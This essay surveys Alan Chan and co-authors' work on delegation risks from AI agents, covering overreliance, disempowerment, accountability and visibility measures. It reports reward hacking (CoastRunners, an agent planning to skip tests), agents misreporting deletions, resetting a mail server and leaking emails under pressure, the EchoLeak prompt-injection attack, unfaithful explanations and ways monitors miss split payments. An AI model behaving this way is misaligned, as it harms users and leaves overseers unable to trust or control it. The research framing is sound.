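# Ceding judgment to AI agents: the delegation risks described by Alan Chan and co-authors

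## The two papers and what they mean by delegating to an agent

An AI agent is an artificial-intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps, and acts in the world, with little human supervision. A user might ask one to plan and book a holiday, for example, and let it choose the flights and hotels. In two papers, the AI governance researcher Alan Chan and a changing group of co-authors warn that people who delegate open-ended tasks in this way may end up relying on systems they neither understand nor control, with no one clearly accountable for the results. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which has 22 authors, describes what makes a system more or less of an agent and which harms to expect as systems become more agentic. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which has 12, examines how regulators,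 companies and the public could find out what agents are doing, and assesses agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to do this. Neither group ran an experiment, so their claims about what agents will do to people are predictions, which they support with argument and with other researchers' studies of existing systems.

Both papers appeared at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, whose researchers had done much to document the harms of algorithms already in use in policing, hiring and health care. In 2023, Chan and his co-authors wanted the same community to look ahead. They had only early products to point to. ChatGPT had plug-ins for Gmail and a web browser, and AutoGPT, a program that strings together calls to OpenAI's GPT-4 model, could attempt a high-level task on the user's computer without further instructions.

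### Agency as a matter of degree

In their 2023 paper, Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and don't draw a line between agents and other systems. They name four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without its operators or designers specifying how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without human intervention. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if it were built to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or making predictions over a long horizon.

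The words "as if" matter because a system can have all four characteristics without wanting anything. Chan and co-authors explicitly set aside consciousness and moral agency.

Chan and his co-authors use a literature review as an example. With a search engine, the user types the queries, clicks on related works, reads the papers, looks through bibliographies, records what is relevant in a document and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and then goes through the related work on the internet by itself. WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing language model, could already do this to some extent.

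A person using a search engine decides which words to search for, which results to open, whether to follow up a bibliography, what to put in the notes and when to stop. The second system makes all of these choices out of the user's sight. The user only names the topic at the start and accepts or rejects the review at the end. Chan and colleagues note that the user would not need to specify which papers were relevant, nor "be able to". The inability is more troubling than the lack of need. Nothing in the finished review shows that the system skipped a paper, so users could notice the gap only if they already had the knowledge of the literature that the review was supposed to supply.

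All four characteristics increase in this example. The user specifies only a topic, no human intervenes between the search and the text, every step serves one objective, and each search depends on what the previous one found. Delegating, in the sense relevant to both papers, means giving an agent a goal and letting it decide how to reach it.

Researchers had studied automated decision-making for years, including software that takes part in decisions about health care or public services. Chan and colleagues see their work as a continuation of that research and expect agents to cause many of the same harms. But they say agents differ in two ways. People who delegate to an agent specify the task but not how to do it, and the agent may keep making decisions in an open-ended environment for a long time.

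Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people who build and profit from these systems. Chan and his 2023 co-authors share this worry, but they chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They argue that anyone who rules out agency in AI systems on principle will fail to recognise "when we are giving up our agency to them". They insist that humans remain responsible throughout.

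### The principal, the agent and the factory robot

The authors also draw intuition from principal-agent theory, the part of economics that studies how one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. In a standard example, shareholders delegate the running of their company to managers, who know things about the business that shareholders do not and may have different goals. Both gaps are essential to the theory, because delegation would not disadvantage the principal if the two parties had the same information and incentives.

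Chan and colleagues treat humans as the principal and algorithmic systems as the agent. Three of their characteristics directly fit this relationship: the agent acts on the principal's behalf (directness of impact), the goals may be long-term (long-term planning), and the principal does not tell the agent how to do the work (underspecification). The agent also has information that the principal lacks, as in the literature review, where the system has read papers that the user has never opened.

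Different incentives are harder to explain, because software isn't paid. The authors hold that one can talk coherently about an algorithmic system's incentives, and an example from elsewhere in their paper shows how. Programmers wanted a system to finish the course in the racing game CoastRunners, but they trained it to maximise its score. It scored highly by leaving the track and turning in circles forever. An employer tries to close this kind of gap with a contract that pays for the right results. The closest equivalent for an AI system is the reward used in training, but in CoastRunners that reward caused the problem. Most people who use an agent also had no part in training it.

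"Visibility into AI Agents" (2024) uses the comparison differently, to argue for visibility, meaning information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. Chan and colleagues observe that people rarely delegate blindly to other people: employers hold performance reviews, shareholders rely on audits, and citizens can request government records. Their argument starts from the lack of comparable arrangements for AI agents.

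Chan and colleagues say that factory robots have no agency, although many are highly autonomous by a common definition from robotics, the ability to operate for a long period without a human operator. Their reason is that the robots work strictly within the factory and their actions affect only the intended outcome, the product on the line. This conclusion is plausible, but the reasoning fits poorly with the rest of the paper. Agency comes in degrees, so it is odd to say that the robots have none. Chan and colleagues also say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, and a robot that welds car doors unaided would seem to rate highly on that. Underspecification gives a better reason. If engineers have fixed every movement in advance, the robot has no choice about how to do the job, so nobody has delegated anything to it in the sense above.

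In 2024 Chan and colleagues condense the four characteristics into one definition. A system has more agency the more directly it acts in the world, the more distant its goals are, and the less people intervene or specify how to reach them. They keep the term "AI agent" for systems that come fairly high on this scale. Image classifiers, which mostly make predictions, rank low. So do foundation models, the large general-purpose models underneath products such as ChatGPT, when used on their own. Scaffolding, their term for any method of structuring calls to a model so that it can better pursue goals, makes these models more agentic. Their example is AutoGPT, which takes a high-level goal and repeatedly has the language model produce reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action. A model that only generates text in one product can therefore be an agent in another.

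### Overreliance, automation bias and disempowerment

Overreliance means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants, so behaviour that is sensible with one agent can be reckless with a less reliable one. Automation bias is a narrower, psychological term for the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. A manager shows automation bias if they see that an agent's sales figure contradicts the firm's books but pass it on because the software produced it.

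People can overrely without any such lapse. Chan and colleagues expect users to turn to agents even for legal and financial matters, because human alternatives, such as hiring a lawyer, may become slower and more expensive by comparison. These users may know that the agent makes mistakes. It is not clear whether their choice is overreliance or the best of some bad options. Better information about the agent's error rate would not make hiring a lawyer cheaper.

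The two papers emphasize different risks. The 2023 paper mentions excessive trust only in passing, citing a 2016 study by Robinette and colleagues, which found that people in an emergency would follow a robot into further danger. There, Chan and colleagues are mainly concerned with ceded power, which they discuss as collective disempowerment. A community loses its capacity to decide how it is governed because power passes to AI systems or to the few who run them. A government might hand taxation policy to a system outright. Or separate groups might each delegate one more central function because doing so benefits them, with no single group seeing enough risk to stop. Chan and colleagues say that neither course is inevitable and that both would result from human decisions.

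The 2024 paper uses "Overreliance and Disempowerment" as the heading for one of its five risks. The others are malicious use, delayed and diffuse impacts, interactions among many agents, and agents that create further agents. This time, Chan and colleagues start with the individual user or institution that relies on an agent in a high-stakes situation, then turn to societies that depend on agents for government services or infrastructure.

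Overreliance and collective disempowerment are different harms, though putting them under one heading makes them look like a small and a large version of the same thing. Suppose a tax-setting system were right every time and no legislature could overrule it. Nobody would be overrelying on it, since its reliability would warrant the trust, but the community would still have lost the power to decide its own taxes. Conversely, a careless user can trust a bad agent with a contract while society carries on as before. So even strong evidence that people overrely on agents does not by itself show that collective disempowerment is under way, and making agents more reliable would do more to reduce overreliance than to prevent disempowerment.

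### What agents could do then and what they can do now

Chan and colleagues conceded in 2024 that agents "sometimes struggle to perform even simple tasks", so it was reasonable to object that the risks mattered little because nobody would delegate to such incompetent systems. They were still concerned, citing growing investment and military and commercial demand. The 2023 paper forecasts more specifically that, even without a major technical breakthrough, training larger models with more data and computing power would probably produce appreciably more agentic systems.

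That forecast has held up well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, which it calls a time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week. The time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a little faster than the roughly four months in METR's original chart.

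*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method for measuring time horizons before the update. The staff estimate how long a skilled human needs for each task, mostly by paying professionals to attempt it. They run the model on the same tasks several times, fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time, and find the human time at which that chance is 50%. The result measures how hard a task the model can manage, though it is easy to misread as how long the model can work alone. The humans used for comparison resemble a new hire or a freelancer more than someone who knows the project.

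The 50% success rate matters most to anyone thinking of delegating. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user can't tell from the time horizon which of these groups a two-hour task belongs to.

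METR's trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

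Models do less well on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems and had its own staff score the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now rate "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier were clearly below it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Time horizons on everyday work also shrink drastically when the required success rate rises above 50%. Faisal relays calculations by the investor Ramez Naam from data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own internal use. At an 80% success rate, Naam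 puts the horizon on real-world tasks at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI.

The remark about simple tasks is thus out of date, at least for software, which makes overreliance a more serious possibility. Users of an agent that handles days of programming don't get the early warning that failures on simple jobs would provide. They have good reason to trust the agent, and may then also trust it with work such as choosing a research direction, where it is weaker and a mistake may take months to show.

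## How delegation can weaken understanding, control and accountability

In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues describe a series of steps by which reliance on agents could go wrong. Agents could become cheaper and faster than the people who do the work now, and individuals and institutions could then use them even in high-stakes matters. An agent could malfunction because of a design flaw or an attack, and a user without the relevant expertise may fail to notice. By then, it may be costly to stop the agent. Eventually, whole societies could depend on agents. Chan and colleagues say only that these things "may" or "could" happen, and each step depends on a different condition.

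### From a cheaper agent to a dependent society

An agent may not be far cheaper than a lawyer once the cost of checking its work is included, since a user with no legal training may have to pay a lawyer to check it. Users save most if they skip the check, which gives them a financial reason to use agents in the way that worries Chan and colleagues. The saving is also hard to predict. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, a critique by Cheong, Hua and colleagues based on US law, cites a finding that the same model can use up to 30 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) on one run of a coding task as on another.

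Agents can take over high-stakes work only if people are willing to use them and the law allows it. Legislators in New York have advanced a bill that would prohibit chatbots from giving legal or medical advice and let users sue the providers. A law like that could stop this kind of delegation early.

Unreliable AI agents might pose little delegation risk if nobody trusted them with anything important. Chan and colleagues considered this objection in 2023, citing work by Raji and co-authors on AI systems that do not work. They accepted that likely failures discourage deployment, but thought hype and heavy investment would usually outweigh this. Raji and co-authors' examples support this reply, since organisations had deployed the broken systems. The philosopher Seth Lazar describes another case, Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*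 (2022). An automated system sent thousands of debt-collection notices to people it classed, rightly or wrongly, as overpaid, using an income-averaging rule it should not have applied. Robodebt was much simpler than an AI agent, but it shows that a government will sometimes use a bad system even when the stakes are high.

How easily users notice a malfunction depends a lot on the task. Cheong and colleagues report two failures from a 2026 study by Shapira and co-authors. One agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email, and its owner could hardly overlook the reset. Another told a researcher that it had deleted certain names from memory. It had removed them from a stored file, but they remained in the current session. The researcher would have had to know how the agent stores information to doubt that answer.

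People may keep trusting a machine even after they notice it malfunctioning. In 2023, Chan and colleagues cited an experiment by Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. The team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, who followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. In the main experiment, the robot guided half of the 26 participants badly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how the robot, which a hidden researcher controlled, led some volunteers into the wrong room and went round in a circle twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by, and all 26 followed it. In further exploratory tests, the robot pointed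 to a dark room with no discernible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had entered.

In Chan and colleagues' explanation, people credited the robot's behaviour to capable and responsible designers. The experimenters suggested instead that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they also suggested that participants may have sensed no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. This makes the study weak evidence about someone who reviews an agent's contract at a desk, but it undermines the assumption that people will stop relying on a machine once they have seen it fail.

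Stopping an agent is disruptive only if the user has no good alternative. Someone who delegates a single letter can write the next one without help, but a firm that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work can't easily go back, especially if its competitors keep using agents. Agents may also start other agents to do parts of a task. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no method for detecting when this had happened, so a user who switched off the original agent might leave others running.

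A whole society becomes dependent on agents only if many of these choices add up. A thousand firms would not be very dependent if each could replace its agents within a week. The risk is greater if they all rely on a few suppliers, or on one underlying model with the same faults everywhere, and if few people can still do the work instead. Fewer clients for lawyers, for example, could mean fewer trained lawyers, which would make the agent look even cheaper by comparison. This can happen without any malfunction. Agents that work well would probably create dependence faster, and a later malfunction would then do more damage.

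### An agent that judges its own hires

Chan and colleagues give the example of a company that tells an agent to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens résumés, conducts interviews, makes the final decision and later analyses how the new staff perform. The researchers warn that a problem such as algorithmic bias could be hard to identify and become deeply entrenched. This is likely because the agent evaluates its own hires.

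Suppose 1,000 people apply, the agent hires 20 of them, and a year later it rates 18 as good. The company sees a success rate of 90%. That figure leaves out the 980 people the agent turned away, some of whom might have done better. Human recruiters don't find out how rejected applicants would have done either, but a manager will usually complain if they keep sending bad candidates. In this company, the agent that chose the staff also rates their work. If it wrongly treats an unbroken career as a sign of commitment, it will turn away parents who took time off, and may then give its best ratings to staff who never take leave. The ratings will match the hiring choices, and the company may take this as proof that the agent works.

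By the time a rejected applicant or a journalist spots the pattern, the company may have no recruiters left, so pausing the agent would leave jobs unfilled while competitors kept hiring. A single company may also have too few records to reveal a bias, which is why Chan and colleagues say the worst consequences may be visible only across many companies. If those companies' agents share a foundation model, the same applicants could be rejected by all of them.

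The company could prevent much of this without understanding how the model works. Managers could rate new staff without seeing the agent's scores, and people could hire a few applicants the agent rejected to see how they do. Both measures cost money, though, and the company probably bought the agent to save money.

### Ceding power by decision or by drift

The 2023 argument is that communities may cede power to AI systems by explicit decision or gradual drift. Drift is harder to oppose because there is no single decision to vote against. In a related discussion of slow-building harms, Chan and colleagues cite evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Each landlord who used it would have been deciding only about their own flats.

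Taking back power delegated to AI agents may be difficult. Designers struggle to specify the right objective for a system, and even a system trained on the right one may do something completely different in a new environment. The people affected will also disagree about what they want from it.

Alternatively, the power may end up with a small group of people. Burrell and Fourcade, whose work Chan and colleagues draw on, describe this group as a "coding elite" of software developers, technology executives, investors and computer science professors, who often move between these roles. Chan and colleagues expect agents to strengthen this group for two reasons. Larger models trained with more computing power tend to be more agentic, and large industrial labs are best placed to build them. More agentic systems could also take over work that algorithms could not do before, such as running a business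 or deciding national economic policy.

Lazar shows how this concentration already works with simpler software. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, informs pre-trial detention decisions in the United States. The chief executive of the company that makes it could tell the engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness, and so affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, that required going through the legislature or the courts.

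These two outcomes are in tension, because a coding elite has power only if it can steer its systems, in which case humans still hold power. Which outcome is more likely depends on how well developers can control agents. Most citizens might feel much the same loss of influence either way, but they would have a better chance of recovering it from an elite, because courts and legislatures can hold executives accountable.

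Critics could object that this argument treats the takeover by agents as inevitable, which gives developers an excuse and regulators no reason to act. Chan and colleagues reply that people can campaign to ban some uses of agents while also working to reduce the harm in case the campaign fails. They admit that such work can make the technology seem more inevitable, and ask researchers to frame it carefully. Their policy suggestions answer the objection better. One is to agree on a threshold of agency above which nobody may use a system in sectors such as energy, finance or criminal justice, which only makes sense if people can still choose. They may not choose restraint, given the commercial and military incentives that the same paper describes.

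### Why one decision does not reveal the plan

Chan and colleagues argue that self-governance requires people to understand why decisions are made as well as what they are. They cite Lazar's "publicity requirement", under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those with power over them use it legitimately and have the right to use it. Lazar argues partly by analogy with consent. Consent is doubtful if people don't know what they are consenting to, and Lazar thinks the same is true when citizens authorise someone to exercise power in secret. Citizens also can't effectively withdraw an authorisation if they can't tell who is acting on it.

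Lazar also imagines someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by luck, does very well. This person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. By analogy, a community that follows an opaque system is less self-determining even when the system's decisions are good.

Lazar wants explanations to cover the rules and evidence behind a decision, whether the system treats like cases alike, who was responsible and who authorised them. This doesn't require every citizen to understand a neural network. One method is a counterfactual explanation, which changes one feature of a case, such as the person's race, to see whether the outcome changes. In *Beyond transparency*, Pamuk is less optimistic, arguing that both counterfactual explanations and transparency can create new relationships of dependence between the public, officials and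 AI experts. Pamuk wants explanations that help the public scrutinise power and assign responsibility for its use.

Agents with long-term goals make the requirement harder to satisfy. Chan and colleagues observe that analysing a single decision probably won't reveal the reasons for a long series of them. For example, if a tax-setting agent cut the tax on electric cars, an analyst could establish which data it used and confirm that it treated all buyers alike. But the agent might be cutting the tax to reduce pollution, or to get drivers to switch so that it can raise the tax in five years and collect more. The cut would look the same in both cases, so the analyst would need to see later decisions, or test what the agent would do in other circumstances, to tell the plans apart.

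An agent's explanation of its own decisions is not a reliable guide to how it made them. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and co-authors in which language models produced plausible explanations for their answers that omitted what had influenced those answers, such as the position of the correct option in earlier examples.

### Who is accountable

A company might know exactly why its agent rejected an applicant and still dispute who should compensate the applicant. Chan and colleagues take the term "responsibility gap" from Goetze, who uses it for the distance between the engineers of autonomous systems and the consequences of using those systems. Like Goetze, they hold that the human designers must be accountable however autonomous the system is.

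Alan Chan and his co-authors respond to critics who worry that talk of AI agency hides the people behind it. They argue that a principal can be responsible for what an agent does, as when courts hold employers liable for negligent hiring after an employee causes harm. They also cite a survey about fictional AI robots, in which respondents tended to hold developers morally responsible. This suggests that the public isn't easily confused about who is responsible, although a company facing a lawsuit has more reason than a survey respondent to blame the AI.

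The employer analogy helps in principle but leaves much unsettled. Negligent hiring concerns an employer's carelessness in choosing someone, so a court needs some idea of what a careful choice is. An employer hiring a driver can check a licence and references, but Cheong and colleagues argue that there is no comparable professional standard for AI agents, because benchmarks rank models without defining competent conduct. They also reject applying *respondeat superior* to AI agents unchanged. This doctrine makes employers liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. Courts decide that scope partly by asking whether the employee was serving a personal purpose, and an AI agent has no personal purposes in this sense.

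Chan and colleagues are right that humans remain responsible, but that principle alone doesn't identify which human the applicant can sue. The applicant could blame the employer, the developer of the hiring agent or the company that trained the underlying model, and each could blame another. According to Cheong and colleagues, without internal logs or the developer's instructions to the model, an outsider often can't tell whether a harmful output came from poor testing, a knowingly accepted risk or a deliberate trade-off. They suggest strict liability for certain harms, which would remove the need to prove fault, or shifting the burden of proof to defendants who control the evidence.

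### Relying on experts without understanding them

Most patients can't follow all of their doctor's reasoning, and most clients can't check their lawyer's work, but we don't usually think they are wrong to rely on these professionals. A loss of understanding is therefore not enough to show that delegating to an AI agent is wrong.

Cheong and colleagues explain part of the difference through fiduciary duties, the legal duties of someone who acts on another's behalf. They focus on four: loyalty to the client, disclosure of what the client would want to know, care in doing the work, and obedience to lawful instructions. A client can trust a lawyer without constant supervision partly because a lawyer who breaks these duties risks losing money, reputation and future work. An AI agent has no assets or reputation to lose, so it lacks this incentive to be loyal.

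They also collect evidence that current agents perform badly on all four duties. Wu and co-authors studied 23 language models and found that most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In the study by Shapira and co-authors, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than their owner made the request sound urgent. Rabanser and co-authors evaluated 14 leading agents and found that, over 18 months, reliability from one run to the next had not improved as much as accuracy.

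These studies date from early 2026, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. The conflict of interest would remain, because a provider could still build its commercial preferences into a very capable agent. Cheong and colleagues may be asking too much on disclosure. They object that an AI agent can't report faithfully how it reached a conclusion, but human experts sometimes rationalise too. Clients are protected more by being able to get a second opinion, complain to a professional body or go elsewhere.

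So the argument from lost understanding must also assume that nobody else makes up for what the user doesn't know. Suppose a bank hires independent auditors to test its lending agent, accepts liability for the agent's errors and keeps enough trained staff to take over. Customers would understand the agent no better than before, but relying on it would be much more reasonable. The company with the hiring agent has none of these safeguards, and their absence is a stronger objection to its arrangement than its managers' lack of understanding of the model.

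Accurate results don't establish that a government has the right to use an opaque system. Lazar considers the objection that a patient would prefer a treatment doctors can't explain to one they can, if it works better. The reply is that the same argument could excuse any unaccountable use of power. A patient can also consent to their own treatment, whereas a government that uses an opaque system decides for everyone, including those who object.

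STOC, the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing, recently had to decide how much understanding to require of authors whose results may well be correct. It introduced new rules for its 2027 meeting because, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it significantly easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The organisers expected more submissions, more mediocre papers and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions.

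STOC lets authors and reviewers use language models, but its *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and makes the authors responsible for the submission. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and nobody may be an author on more than five. Each also needs a video of about 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the work. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

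A proof can be correct even if its author doesn't understand it. The video rule matters partly because researchers also use STOC to learn from one another, and an author who can't explain a proof is little help with that. Named authors also give the community someone to question if the proof turns out to be wrong. In effect, STOC lets researchers delegate the work but expects them to understand and answer for the result.

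The organisers call the rules experiments, and it is too early to know whether they improve understanding. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years and the committee's forecast of 1,200 to 1,600, though there might have been more without the five-paper limit. The video is an imperfect test because reviewers don't have to watch it, and an author who has learned to explain an AI-written proof may still be unable to spot a mistake in it.

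## Agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs

Someone who delegates a task usually can't see how the agent carries it out, but the deployer often can. The deployer is the company or other body that runs an AI system and serves it to users, so the agent's inputs and outputs pass through its computers. In "Visibility into AI Agents", Chan and colleagues examine what deployers could achieve by labelling their agents' outputs, checking the agents' activity as it happens and keeping records of it. Services that agents use, such as banks and booking sites, could do some of this too, but each would see only its own dealings with an agent.

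| Measure | What it provides | When it helps | Who mainly gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A marker showing that an AI agent, and possibly which one, is involved | During an interaction, and later in tracing it | The person or service dealing with the agent; regulators |
| Real-time monitoring | Alerts about problematic activity, which the deployer can pause or block | While the agent is working | The deployer or service provider; sometimes the user or the authorities |
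| Activity log | A stored record of certain inputs and outputs | After the event | The deployer or service provider; investigators and regulators |

Users barely appear in the last column. They get information mainly when a deployer asks them to approve an action or lets them read the log, and even then they may not pay attention. The measures are therefore better suited to identifying who is accountable for a harm than to preventing users from relying too much on an agent. Chan and colleagues also want societies to know how much people rely on agents and whether that reliance is justified. Governments could estimate the amount of reliance by counting identifiers in, say, financial transactions, but to judge whether it is justified, they would also need to know how often the agents make mistakes.

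### Identifiers and agent cards

An identifier can be as simple as a line of text in the request an agent sends to a website. For an image, it could be a watermark, though users can sometimes remove it. Deployers would have to decide which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an agent was involved. A bank may need to know exactly which agent is moving money, while someone chatting with customer service may only want to know that they aren't talking to a person.

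Chan and colleagues suggest attaching further information to an agent's identifier, in what they call an agent card. Part of the card would cover the underlying system, including its test results and previous incidents. Another part would describe the individual agent: whether a user or another agent created it, which tools and permissions it has, how long it will run and how easily people can oversee it. The card could also name the user, the developers and the company supplying the computing power. If a regulator received complaints about an agent running financial scams, it could match the identifier on the transactions to the card and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

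The card could list both the goal the user gave the agent and the goal the agent appears to be pursuing. For the CoastRunners system, these would have been finishing the course and collecting points. The second entry would be more useful, but somebody would have to watch the agent for a while before filling it in.

### Why monitoring needs clear rules and logs need time

Agents act too fast and in too many places for people to watch everything, so software would probably do most of the real-time monitoring. It has to decide immediately whether to flag an action, which works best when an agent breaks a clear rule, such as by using a forbidden tool, leaking sensitive data or exceeding a usage limit. For example, a monitor could stop a hiring agent from opening medical records, but it couldn't tell at the time whether the agent had turned away the best candidate.

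Monitoring also doesn't require storing a record of what the agent did. Chan and colleagues compare it to a messaging app that deletes abusive messages without keeping a chat history. Some cloud providers already offered business customers language models with abuse monitoring and either no logs or logs kept only briefly, for 72 hours in Google's case.

Keeping logs for only a short time is inadequate for harms that take months to appear. A hiring agent's bias might show only after a year of appointments, by which time the company using it may have replaced the agent. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that logs may have to be kept long after the agent is gone. If the company gave a new agent the old one's instructions and memory, investigators might also need to combine both agents' logs.

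By default, Anthropic deleted inputs and outputs after 30 days, but it kept them for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic also let approved customers opt for no retention. Ezell and colleagues recommend a retention period similar to Anthropic's 30-day default, with an extension if an incident needs investigating. This doesn't help with a harm that nobody notices in the first month. For slow harms, it is better to follow their other suggestion and keep logs longer from the start where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account.

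### An invented example: 40 wrong payments

Suppose a small firm lets an agent pay its suppliers, and the agent wrongly pays 40 invoices of $480 each, $19,200 in all. The deployer flags only single payments above $500, a rule like the one Chan and colleagues suggest, in which the user reviews any transaction above a certain amount. None of the 40 payments is flagged, because each is $20 below the limit.

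Tracking the daily total would work better. If the deployer also paused the agent before its payments for the day exceeded $5,000, the first ten invoices would go through, for $4,800. The monitor would hold the eleventh, which would bring the total to $5,280, and the firm would lose a quarter of what it lost before. But an agent that paid two invoices a day would spend only $960 daily and finish all 40 in 20 days without an alert. Four agents paying ten invoices each would also stay under the limit unless the monitor added their payments together. That would require information showing that all four worked for the same firm, which an identifier linked to the user could provide.

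Neither rule checks whether the firm owes the money. A genuine batch of month-end bills would also trigger the daily limit. Comparing each invoice with the firm's orders would be a more direct test, and that rule is clear enough for software to apply.

The log becomes useful once somebody notices the loss. A good log would contain the time, amount and recipient of each payment, the documents the agent had read and the requests it sent to the bank. The firm could then find all 40 payments and try to recover them. If the bank had recorded an identifier, that identifier would point to the particular agent and, through the card, to the deployer and to the firm as the user, but it would not settle which of them should bear the loss.

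### Knowing what happened without knowing why

Chan and colleagues distinguish visibility from explainability, which is about whether anyone can understand why a system produced a particular output. This is slightly confusing because their definition of visibility also includes "why" people use agents, meaning the purpose of using one. For example, the firm used its agent to pay bills, but knowing that doesn't explain why the agent paid the wrong ones.

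The log might record that the agent opened an email and then made 40 payments. The agent could have mistaken old invoices for new ones, or the email could have contained hidden instructions from a fraudster, an attack known as prompt injection. If the hidden text is in the log, investigators have a strong lead, but they still may not know why the agent followed it.

Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Public accounts describe the attack but don't establish whether Copilot failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether Microsoft's fix addressed the cause.

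Ezell and colleagues want deployers to keep logs of the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. They cite an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a coding evaluation by skipping tests. But they acknowledge that this reasoning can be misleading, as in the experiments by Turpin and co-authors. Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to be able to rerun an incident, which requires the exact version of the model, its settings and all its inputs. Investigators could then remove the suspicious email and see whether the agent still made the payments. Since much of this material is private or commercially sensitive, they would put a redacted version in the incident report and have companies keep the rest for investigators who ask for it.

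### Surveillance, gatekeepers and agents without a deployer

If people use agents for shopping, banking and correspondence, records of the agents' activity will reveal much about the users' lives. Chan and colleagues concede that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because much of their activity passes through deployers, and that governments or deployers could abuse this access. Their main remedy is to collect less information where the risk is lower. They would also restrict who can see the information collected. A regulator might normally receive only totals or records without names, and would have to show a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator, before seeing a particular user's records. Alternatively, users or their representatives could control the data through a trust.

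Identifiers could also give large deployers more power. If banks accepted only agents from a few certified companies, users would have to choose from those companies' products, even if none worked well in the users' language. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards and requiring identifiers only for higher-risk services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens. They also want free tools that let people add identifiers to their own agents, and cite as a model Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites.

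Some people run agents on their own hardware or on rented computers, without a deployer. Cloud companies could look for unusually large operations and ask those customers to prove that they have adopted visibility measures. But a handful of companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society. Services could instead turn away agents without identifiers, although an agent might avoid this check by using the service's website as a person would.

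In 2024, Chan and colleagues expected deployers to account for a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. That reason is weaker now that downloadable models are only months behind the best. This matters most for deliberate misuse, because a fraudster has good reason to avoid deployers, while a firm that trusts its invoice agent too much will probably use a commercial product.

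Given these costs, Chan and colleagues assess the three measures but do not call for their immediate adoption. They add that visibility alone is not enough, because people harmed by agents may lack the power to intervene even if they know exactly what happened.

### From identifying agents to limiting them

In later papers, Chan and various co-authors work out how to make identifiers trustworthy and combine them with limits on what agents can do. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of a system, roughly one user's chat session. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one.

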